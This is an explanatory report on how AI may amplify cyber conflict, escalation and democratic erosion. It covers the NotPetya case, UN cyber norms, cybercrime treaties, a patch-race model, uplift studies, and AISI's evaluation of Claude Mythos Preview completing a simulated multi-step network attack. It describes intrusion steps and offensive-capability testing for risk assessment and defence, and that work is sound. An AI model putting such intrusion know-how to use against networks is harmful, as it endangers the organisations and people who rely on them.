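# AI and the management of cyber, geopolitical and democratic risks

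## What counts as risk, amplification and resilience

Societies had ways of containing cyberattacks, crises between states and the weakening of democracy before advanced artificial intelligence (AI) existed. AI may change who can cause these harms, how quickly and to how many people, and how well those defences work. Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as those behind chatbots, that can write text and software, analyse data and plan tasks in many fields. The three kinds of harm also affect one another. A cyberattack during a military stand-off can look like the start of a war, and a government that feels under attack may find it easier to silence its opponents. A society's combined exposure is the expected harm from all three, taking into account the chance that they happen at the same time or cause one another.

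### Three kinds of harm

Cyber conflict is the hostile use of computer networks by states, or by groups working for them, to spy on an opponent, disrupt its systems or destroy its data. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military, hit Ukraine. It copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and disabled companies around the world that had no part in the conflict. Criminals use many of the same techniques, especially in ransomware attacks, where the attacker encrypts a victim's data and demands payment to unlock it.

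Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war.

Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of fair elections, civil liberties and checks on power, usually by elected leaders. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution, narrow the powers of the constitutional court and redraw the electoral map. Parliament approved each step. Erosion is harder to notice and measure than a coup because there is no single day on which democracy ends.

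### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Harms this different are hard to compare without a common way of taking them apart. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, borrows one from national-security planning. In FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) it reads:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses, in institutions as well as machines, that let them succeed. Consequence is the harm that follows, including how far it spreads and how others react to it. The formula has long been used in counter-terrorism. *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, found that the literature mostly defines risk by these three factors.

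Because the factors multiply, a large reduction in any one of them greatly reduces the overall risk. The polio virus still exists, but vaccination made most people immune, and the risk collapsed. FAS applies the same reasoning to nuclear arms control. Hotlines between capitals made each side less vulnerable to misreading the other, while treaties that capped arsenals limited the consequences if deterrence failed. Democratic erosion fits the scheme less well because it is a slow process rather than a single event, but we can still ask who wants to weaken the checks on power, which checks are weak, and what citizens would lose if those checks failed.

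Suppose a hospital faces one attempted ransomware attack every five years on average, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $50 million. Now suppose AI raises each factor by half.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (attempts per year) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Vulnerability (chance that an attempt succeeds) | 10% | 15% |
| Consequence (loss per successful attack) | $50 million | $75 million |
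| Risk (expected loss per year) | $1 million | about $3.4 million |

The risk is about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375), though no single change looks alarming. To bring the risk back to its original level through better security alone, the hospital would have to cut the chance of a successful attack from 15% to about 4.4%.

All three factors can plausibly rise together. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, applies the formula to a cyberattack. AI tools speed up the work, from scouting a target to writing the code that breaks in, so people who already had the motive gain the means. Attackers can also use these tools to deceive employees at scale with individually tailored messages. Once inside, an attacker may set off failures that spread from one connected system to the next. This is amplification, a rise in the likelihood, speed,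 scale or severity of a harm whose causes and actors were already known. Whether AI also creates new kinds of risk is disputed.

### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence gives a reliable measure of risk only if the factors do not influence one another, and they do. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among its terms and treats an intelligent opponent as a natural hazard, even though attackers look at the defences and choose their actions accordingly.

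Suppose ten hospitals like the one above face two attempted attacks a year in total and have an average vulnerability of 10%. Multiplying these figures gives 0.2 successful attacks a year. But if one hospital has a vulnerability of 55% and the other nine have 5%, attackers who can identify the weak one will direct both attempts at it. The expected number of successes is then 1.1 a year, more than five times the estimate. The formula also understates the benefit of securing the weak hospital. With the threat to each hospital fixed at 0.2 attempts a year, reducing the weak hospital's vulnerability to 5% would prevent 0.1 successful attacks a year, compared with one a year when attackers choose their targets. Cox therefore recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

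AI adds another source of correlation, because one advance can affect every factor at once. Suppose that, for the single hospital, AI progress is equally likely to double all three factors or to change nothing. Each factor then rises by half on average, as in the table. Multiplying those averages gives 3.4 times the original risk, but the expected risk is 4.5 times the original, the average of 8 and 1. The correlation can also be negative. If the same advance arms attackers and helps defenders repair their systems, vulnerability falls as threat rises, and multiplying the averages overstates the risk.

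More elaborate models have the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten parameters has forty-five. Most current models still assume the parameters are independent, which the paper considers rarely justified. FAS treats its own formula as a rule of thumb. The formula is most useful for showing where a danger or a remedy acts, and the 3.4 in the example is not a forecast but an illustration of how increases compound.

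### What AI agents can do in late 2026

How much AI raises any of the factors depends partly on what it can do unaided. AI agents are systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction, and they can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The nonprofit METR measures this ability by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, given as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months. The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom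 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The scale needs careful interpretation because equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend is similar inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, while people still set the priorities. By the company's estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, double the share in March. They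 succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing the code to run a model for users. Agents' judgement also lags behind. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

### Marginal risk and uplift

A high score on such tests indicates a capability, which Jackson and colleagues call a source of risk rather than a risk in itself. Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and a target that cannot stop them. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Uplift is the measured improvement in what a person or group can do with AI, compared with what they can do without it. The literature often treats the two as the same, but uplift measures performance at a task rather than harm in the world.

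Suppose 10 in 100 novices can complete one step of a cyberattack with a search engine, and 25 in 100 can do so with a new AI model, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If 23 in 100 could already do it with last year's model, the new release adds only 2 points, and its marginal risk may be small even though the uplift from AI as a whole is large. If defenders have since fixed the vulnerability that this step exploits, the marginal risk may be close to zero.

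To turn such comparisons into an estimate of harm, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk of a given scenario without language models, drawn from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, and then estimates what AI adds. Barrett and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks. Their study, which Jackson and colleagues summarise, looks for uplift in the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step, and the size of the damage. The first two are part of threat, the third depends on vulnerability as well as skill, and the last is consequence. The study found uplift across attack types. In some scenarios AI mainly gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them work faster or let less skilled people carry out attacks.

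As AI becomes part of ordinary work, investigators find it harder to identify attacks that happened without it, which are the baseline for estimating uplift. Incident databases seldom record AI's role. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may soon be able to estimate uplift only by recruiting volunteers and comparing those with AI to those without it.

The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters, and the developer cannot later withdraw them or enforce limits on their use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for judging each release against existing tools and closed models. A model that only reproduces what is cheaply available elsewhere adds little risk, so testing should concentrate on releases that match or exceed the best closed models. This argument is persuasive because a regulator who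 ignores the alternatives may restrict a useful model without preventing any harm.

But small increases in risk compound. If a regulator approves any model that raises the risk by no more than a tenth over the previous model, twelve successive releases can all pass while the risk grows to as much as 3.1 times the original (1.1 to the twelfth power). The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, calls this the "boiling frog" problem and concludes that marginal risk needs to be judged against a fixed level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release by comparison with the previous one. Comparing open models with the best closed models has a similar weakness, because that standard rises too. Open models can stay a few months behind for years while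 becoming far more dangerous in absolute terms.

A regulator needs both approaches. It can use marginal risk to judge whether stopping a particular release would achieve anything, and a fixed limit to judge whether the accumulated risk is still acceptable. It can't settle either question on the day of release, because users can later retrain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

### The four functions of resilience

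The total need not grow in proportion to uplift, because society can also change. Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists measures for each of these four functions, and a ransomware attack on a hospital shows how the functions differ.

- **Resist:** make the shock less likely or less severe before it comes. The hospital requires a second proof of identity at login, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.
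- **Absorb:** keep critical functions going during the shock. The hospital divides its network into sealed segments, so that it can isolate infected machines while intensive care runs on backup systems.
- **Recover:** restore normal service afterwards. Staff rebuild the records from copies that they keep offline, out of the attacker's reach, and the hospital pays no ransom.
- **Adapt:** become less vulnerable to the next shock. The hospital reports the incident to a body that can warn others, and changes its own systems in the light of what went wrong.

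In the formula, resistance mostly lowers vulnerability, absorption and recovery lower consequence, and adaptation lowers whichever factor the last attack exposed. These functions overlap. For example, offline backups speed recovery, but they may also deter an attacker who wants a ransom, which reduces the threat. All four functions depend largely on preparedness measures, which are put in place before a shock to make it less likely or less harmful. Offline backups, for instance, must be made before an attacker encrypts the records.

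AI can serve these functions too. An agent that finds flaws in software lets a hospital's suppliers repair them early, but it also lets an attacker exploit them first. The offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same technology. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms.

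An organisation cannot be resilient alone. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports were ready to operate again fairly quickly. Flights were still delayed because the roads and railways had not recovered and airline staff could not get to work.

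## How cyber conflict has been contained

Cyber defence has always depended on cooperation, because an attacker can reach one organisation through machines that belong to another. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet and slowed the computers it reached until they were unusable. By the usual estimate it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of those then online. No one was responsible for coordinating a response. Some universities disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, so they missed the emails that explained how to stop it. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, and most countries now have a national team of this kind.

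### From entry to damage

An intruder first needs a way in, such as a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in software. Once inside, the intruder looks for an administrator's password, uses it to reach other machines on the network, and only then steals, encrypts or destroys data. Months can pass between entry and damage, and defenders can interrupt the attack at any point.

The earliest control is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which aims to fix software flaws before attackers use them. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing it, which gives the maker time to write a patch (an update that closes the flaw). Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret instead so that they can exploit it, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed if someone else finds it. A patch protects only the people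 who install it, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. Users who are slow to update are therefore in more danger after the release than before it.

During an attack, response teams isolate infected machines, remove the intruder and restore the data. Incident reporting lets other likely targets learn from what the teams find. The European Union's NIS2 directive, for example, gives operators of important services 24 hours to send a first warning of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Insurance pays for part of the loss and can also prevent attacks, since insurers may refuse to cover a company that has no offline backups or relies on passwords alone.

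Attribution, sanctions and prosecution target the attacker. Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack and saying so, publicly or privately. Investigators compare attackers' code, rented servers and working hours, and governments may add intelligence from inside the attacker's organisation. Courts can punish offenders within their reach but can do much less about military officers whose own government ordered the attack. Robert Morris, who released an internet worm in 1988, received three years' probation, community service and a fine.

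### NotPetya

*NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), traces the June 2017 attack of that name to M.E.Doc, tax software that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used to file their returns. The attackers stole an employee's password at the firm that made M.E.Doc, exploited a server that no one had updated in four years, and hid a back door in the program's updates, which customers then installed.

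From there NotPetya spread using two tools. EternalBlue, built by the US National Security Agency (NSA), used a flaw in Windows to run code on other machines. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for five years. Microsoft patched newer versions of Windows shortly before a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool in April 2017. In May another worm, WannaCry, used EternalBlue and caused about $4 billion in losses, yet millions of computers were still unpatched in June. The second tool, Mimikatz, collected passwords from an infected machine's memory. With an administrator's password, NotPetya could also enter patched machines, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole network.

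The Danish company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa. Its IT staff had planned and budgeted to divide the network into segments, but the work never started because it did not count towards IT executives' pay. Within minutes NotPetya was disabling offices around the world, and it paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. The screens displayed a ransom demand, but paying it could not have recovered the data.

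Maersk had backups of most servers, but not of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that determine who may use which system. Each controller could restore the others, which protected the company if they failed separately but not if a single event disabled them all. NotPetya wiped every controller except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Employees carried its data by plane to Britain. The company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and recovered fully in almost two months.

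The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, estimated the harm to companies that the malware never infected. They searched company filings and about 4,500 news articles and identified eight listed firms that NotPetya had hit directly, which reported about $1.8 billion in costs between them. Those firms' customers lost a further $7.3 billion in profits, an estimate the study calls conservative. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers and did not spread further down the supply chain. Most of the affected customers could borrow from their banks to maintain investment and employment, which is absorption in the sense of the previous section, and many later found additional suppliers.

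All these figures are uncertain. For example, the drug company Merck lost $670 million according to the data that Crosignani and colleagues use, which cover only 2017, and $870 million according to the Columbia study. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

*Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*, published by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, reports that the US Central Intelligence Agency had concluded by January 2018 that hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, were responsible for NotPetya. In February the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia, which was then an unusual step (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*). Russia denied responsibility. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, and the EU did so in July 2020 under a sanctions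 scheme for cyberattacks that it had created the year before. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers, none of whom has stood trial. The same GRU unit later attacked Ukraine repeatedly, so punishment did not stop it, though it may have made Russia more careful about where its malware spreads.

NotPetya changed how insurers cover cyberattacks sooner than it changed Russia's behaviour. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" in its property policies. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2021 and 2023, reasoning that the exclusion was meant for conventional military action, and the parties settled in 2024. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Companies therefore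 have clearer contracts but less protection against the largest attacks, and governments may have to bear the cost of those.

The US government also became more open about how it handles software vulnerabilities when, in November 2017, it published the criteria its agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The government still makes these decisions, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

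### What states have promised one another

NotPetya appears to have violated norms that Russia had helped to write. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states use information technology, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Under these norms, states should not damage infrastructure that serves the public, harm one another's emergency response teams or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks. They should protect their own infrastructure, help others on request, keep supply chains free of hidden malicious functions and report vulnerabilities responsibly.

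These norms are not law. The United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the final report of a five-year working group, distinguishes them from states' binding obligations under international law, which include the ban on the use of force and on intervention in another state's affairs. Governments disagree about when a cyber operation breaches those obligations. The norm on infrastructure applies only to activity that already violates international law, and none of the 11 norms bans espionage. No UN body investigates alleged violations or imposes penalties for them.

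Governments have argued for years about whether to negotiate a binding treaty on cyber conflict. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) reviewed more than 800 statements on the norms from the working group's 11 sessions. Most states that spoke on the question in 2023 wanted to put the existing norms into practice, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others wanted a treaty. Russia argued that voluntary rules benefit only countries with advanced capabilities. The United States, Germany and others replied that the real problem is that states break the existing rules. NotPetya partly supports this reply. A treaty would have made the breach clearer, but Russia could have denied responsibility just as easily without a trusted way to establish it.

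The working group's successor, the UN Global Mechanism, is permanent. At its first substantive session, on 20–24 July 2026, Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian information-security association NAMIB. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the body decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. States vetoed 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, and a single state could exclude an applicant without giving reasons. The Mechanism's two specialist groups, on security threats and on helping countries build their defences, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

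The most practical product of these talks so far may be a directory of officials whom governments can call during an incident. Like the nuclear hotlines of the Cold War, it is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. Officials rehearsed using it in March 2025, but its value in a serious crisis is still unknown.

### The cybercrime treaties

Cybercrime treaties bind the states that join them, but they deal with prosecuting offenders and do not limit what governments do to one another. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, open since 2001, requires its members to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give police the power to secure electronic evidence, and help one another's investigations. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention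 on Cybercrime* (2026). It has also influenced states that have not joined. By December 2025, 134 states had criminal laws largely in line with it, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. A newer protocol to speed up the exchange of evidence had four parties in June 2026, one short of the five it needs to take effect.

Russia never joined the Budapest Convention and instead campaigned for a UN treaty. It wanted the treaty to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text deals mainly with offences such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries have signed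 it, though not the United States. Only three have ratified it, and 40 must do so before it takes effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that all three, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, rejected the clause that would let the International Court of Justice settle disputes.

The convention also requires states to share electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human-rights groups object that some governments set such sentences for peaceful dissent. States can refuse requests they believe are politically motivated, so the protection of dissidents depends largely on how firmly states use that right.

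Talks on a supplementary protocol may widen the UN Cybercrime Convention before anyone has tested it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and a broader Russian one that includes extremism and "public disorder". The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want proof of a gap in existing law. Their caution is sensible, because vague offences would do little to stop intrusions and give governments another way to silence critics.

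Neither treaty would have brought the NotPetya suspects to court. States may refuse to extradite their own citizens, and Russia's constitution forbids it.

### Why cyber conflict has rarely become war

If punishment is weak and the norms are not enforced, something else must explain why cyberattacks have not led to open war. Political scientists have offered four explanations.

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness emphasise that governments could do more damage than they do, but hold back because they fear retaliation, harm to civilians and the reuse of their own weapons against them. Lennart Maschmeyer stresses that attackers usually have less control over an operation's effects when they make it faster or more damaging. NotPetya, which also infected the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, fits this pattern well.

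Erik Gartzke argues that cyberattacks have low military value on their own because victims can often repair the damage and a computer failure cannot force them to surrender territory. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett see a continuous contest in which states gain by stealing secrets and weakening rivals in many small steps. In their view, this strategy depends on staying below the threshold of war.

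The 2007 attack on Estonia is consistent with all four. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, floods of traffic disrupted the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers for about three weeks. Russia refused to help with the investigation, and Estonia convicted only one person, a local student. No one died, the damage was temporary and Estonia could not prove that the Russian state had directed the attack, so its NATO allies had little reason to consider force. They set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn the next year.

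Stuxnet fits less well with the idea that cyber weapons have little military use. The worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010 by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. It reached a target that might otherwise have required bombing, but the gain was limited because Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching. The worm also spread beyond Natanz to about 100,000 computers, though its developers had designed it to damage only equipment set up like the plant's. Iran did not go to war over the attack. Hackers whom US officials linked to Iran later disrupted American banks' websites and wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. This pattern is consistent with the theory of continuous contest.

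Ukraine is the best test of restraint, because Russia had little reason to spare Ukrainian networks once it launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the Viasat network, which Ukraine's military used, and cut remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. In December 2023, an attack on the telephone company Kyivstar left about 24 million customers without service, many of them for days. But missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's power supply than hackers have.

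Part of the reason is that Ukraine had prepared. Russian hackers had cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. A week before the invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that ministries could store data in commercial data centres abroad. Early in the war, a missile struck a government data centre. Foreign companies moved the data, supplied satellite links and looked for intruders. In April 2022 the national response team and the Slovak security company ESET stopped another attack on the power grid. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of Russia's poor record is due to this defence and how much to the limits of cyber weapons. Microsoft also found in 2022 that Russia was confining its destructive programs to networks inside Ukraine, which it had not done with NotPetya. This suggests that Russia had better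 control of the programs, wanted to keep NATO out of the war, or both.

In February 2024, US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to China, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators, in some cases at least five years earlier. The group used the networks' own administrative tools, which made it hard to notice, and took little that would obviously be useful for spying. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. If the agencies are right, the lack of damage so far is little evidence that China would show restraint in a war, for example over Taiwan. Defenders can also remove such access if they find it, which gives the attacker a reason to use it early.

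### What datasets and war games add

Larger studies mostly support the view that cyberattacks have had modest effects. Valeriano and Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found 110 cyber incidents, which involved only 20 of the pairs. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen later studied 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016 and found that about 4% produced even a temporary political concession. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared 1,841 cyberattacks with 26,289 violent events during the earlier war in eastern Ukraine, from 2014 to 2016, and found that the cyberattacks had no clear effect on the fighting. All three studies rely on incidents that became public, so they miss successful secret operations, and none covers a war between two leading cyber powers.

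War games let researchers study crises that have not happened. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University says in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that players respond completely differently to a cyberattack than to a physical one. The largest of these experiments, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), had 580 players, in teams that each acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was similarly vulnerable.

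In the game, teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams with a cyber weapon, whose confidence made them more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams also gave commanders advance authority to launch or turned to automation, and either step would raise the risk of an accident. Players do not face real deaths, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of how often a real crisis would escalate.

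The design of the networks may also affect the risk of escalation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a highly centralised command system is efficient but gives an opponent a tempting target, which creates incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complex networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces carry a different risk, because an intruder who means to disrupt only conventional operations could appear to be preparing a nuclear attack.

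## How AI changes cyberattack and defence

Breaking into a well-run network usually takes skilled people weeks of work, and the shortage of such people has probably limited cyberattacks as much as sanctions or norms have. AI agents can now do much of this work, which makes attacks cheaper and faster and lets less skilled people attempt them. But the agents also help software makers find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

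### Cost, speed and the number of attackers

A criminal attack is profitable when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose an attempt takes 20 hours of a skilled intruder's time at $100 an hour, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The intruder then needs $200,000 from each success to break even. If an AI agent makes the same attempt for $50, the break-even point falls to $5,000, and targets as small as a dental practice become worth attacking. In reality the break-even point falls by less, because criminals also have to rent servers, launder money and avoid arrest.

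A faster attack also leaves defenders less time to interrupt it. If steps that once took months take a few hours, a security team that works office hours may arrive to find the attack finished.

The number of capable attackers grows when people with a motive but little skill can set a goal and leave the technical steps to an AI agent. Before the latest models existed, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, forecast that AI tools would very probably give more states and criminals the means to break into networks in the years to 2027. The NCSC maintains that view in its annual review for 2026. According to its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), attackers' goals are unlikely to change much, but their speed, scale and efficiency are highly likely to rise.

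### A race to find flaws

Attackers and defenders compete most directly over software flaws, since both can use the same AI to search the same code. A simple model of one undiscovered flaw helps show what happens when both search faster. Attackers find the flaw at a rate *a* and defenders at a rate *d*, so in any short period each side's chance of finding it is its rate times the length of the period. Once defenders find the flaw, writing and installing the fix takes a time *T*.

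A target escapes this flaw only if the defenders find it first, which has probability d/(a + d), and the attackers then fail to find it while the fix is on its way, which has probability e^(−aT). The chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place is therefore:

1 − [d/(a + d)] · e^(−aT)

The table starts from invented but plausible values and then changes them.

| Case | a (per month) | d (per month) | T (months) | Chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix |
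|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 45% |
| AI triples both search rates | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 63% |
| AI triples both rates, and fixes take a third of the time | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 45% |
| AI triples only the defenders' rate | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 30% |
| AI triples only the attackers' rate | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 78% |

When both sides speed up equally, defenders still find the flaw first two times in three. They are worse off because attackers do three times as much searching in the two months before the fix is in place. Defenders can't fully make up for this by searching more. Even if they found every flaw immediately, attackers searching at the tripled rate would have a 45% chance of finding a given flaw during the two months it took to fix.

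The model assumes that the attackers' rate stays constant, but attackers can learn from a published patch where to look. Suppose the software's maker spends the first month writing the patch in private and customers spend the second installing it. If publication raises the attackers' rate from 0.1 to 1 a month, the chance at the starting point rises from 45% to 78%.

It also assumes that *T* doesn't depend on how many flaws defenders find, but the same staff have to install all the fixes. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for flaws that had been hidden for years. If that rush doubled the delay to four months, the chance would be 80% in the case where AI triples both rates.

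Other assumptions make the figures too pessimistic. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, choose a victim and get past other defences, so the 45% figure overstates the chance of a break-in. The two searches also aren't independent, because people who use the same AI model tend to find the same flaws. That hurts defenders when both sides get the model on the same day and helps them when they get it first. The calculation covers only one flaw at a time, so it leaves out the possibility that AI will let programmers remove flaws before release, leaving fewer for attackers to find. Finally, many intruders use a stolen password or a flaw that has been public for years. Those attacks don't require a search for new flaws, and their success depends on how long the target takes to fix a known weakness.

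### Estimates of uplift

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) contains in full the estimates by Barrett and colleagues that Jackson and colleagues summarise. The study, from December 2025, models nine scenarios, from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario, an attacker has to complete every step in a series, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Small improvements across the steps therefore compound. A ten-step attack works 11% of the time if each step succeeds 80% of the time, and 35% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time.

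Nobody has good data on how much AI improves each step, so the researchers asked specialists. Nine of the 43 they approached took part. These experts considered one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and estimated each factor for attackers whose AI could solve progressively harder tasks from two standard hacking tests. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Then they discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their numbers in private. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from one another while limiting the pressure to agree.

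Each expert took weeks or months to make fifty such estimates for one scenario. So for the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible ones.

With the AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for deceptive emails, because AI could already research people and write to them individually. More attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and larger losses per successful attack all contributed, and no single factor dominated in every scenario. Ransomware attacks on small companies increased far more than those on large ones. The expected loss fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by top state agencies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes mislead such attackers, but part of the fall is an artefact,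 because the experts also gave narrower ranges that left out the worst outcomes.

In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times higher. A gap that large makes the totals useless for setting policy, and Murray and colleagues advise against relying on the exact numbers. The finding that risk increases is more believable than the size of the increase, but even that finding assumes that attackers have full use of the best models and that defences stay as they are.

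### Tests on simulated networks

Those estimates cover AI that is now more than a year old. More recent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In some tests, models solve puzzles by breaking into a deliberately flawed program. In others, called "cyber ranges", they must get from a first foothold in a simulated company network to full control of it.

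In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a clear advance over earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to a summary of the results by AppSec Adventures (2026). The network it attacked was small and weakly defended, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview could not at that point reliably attack well-protected networks on its own.

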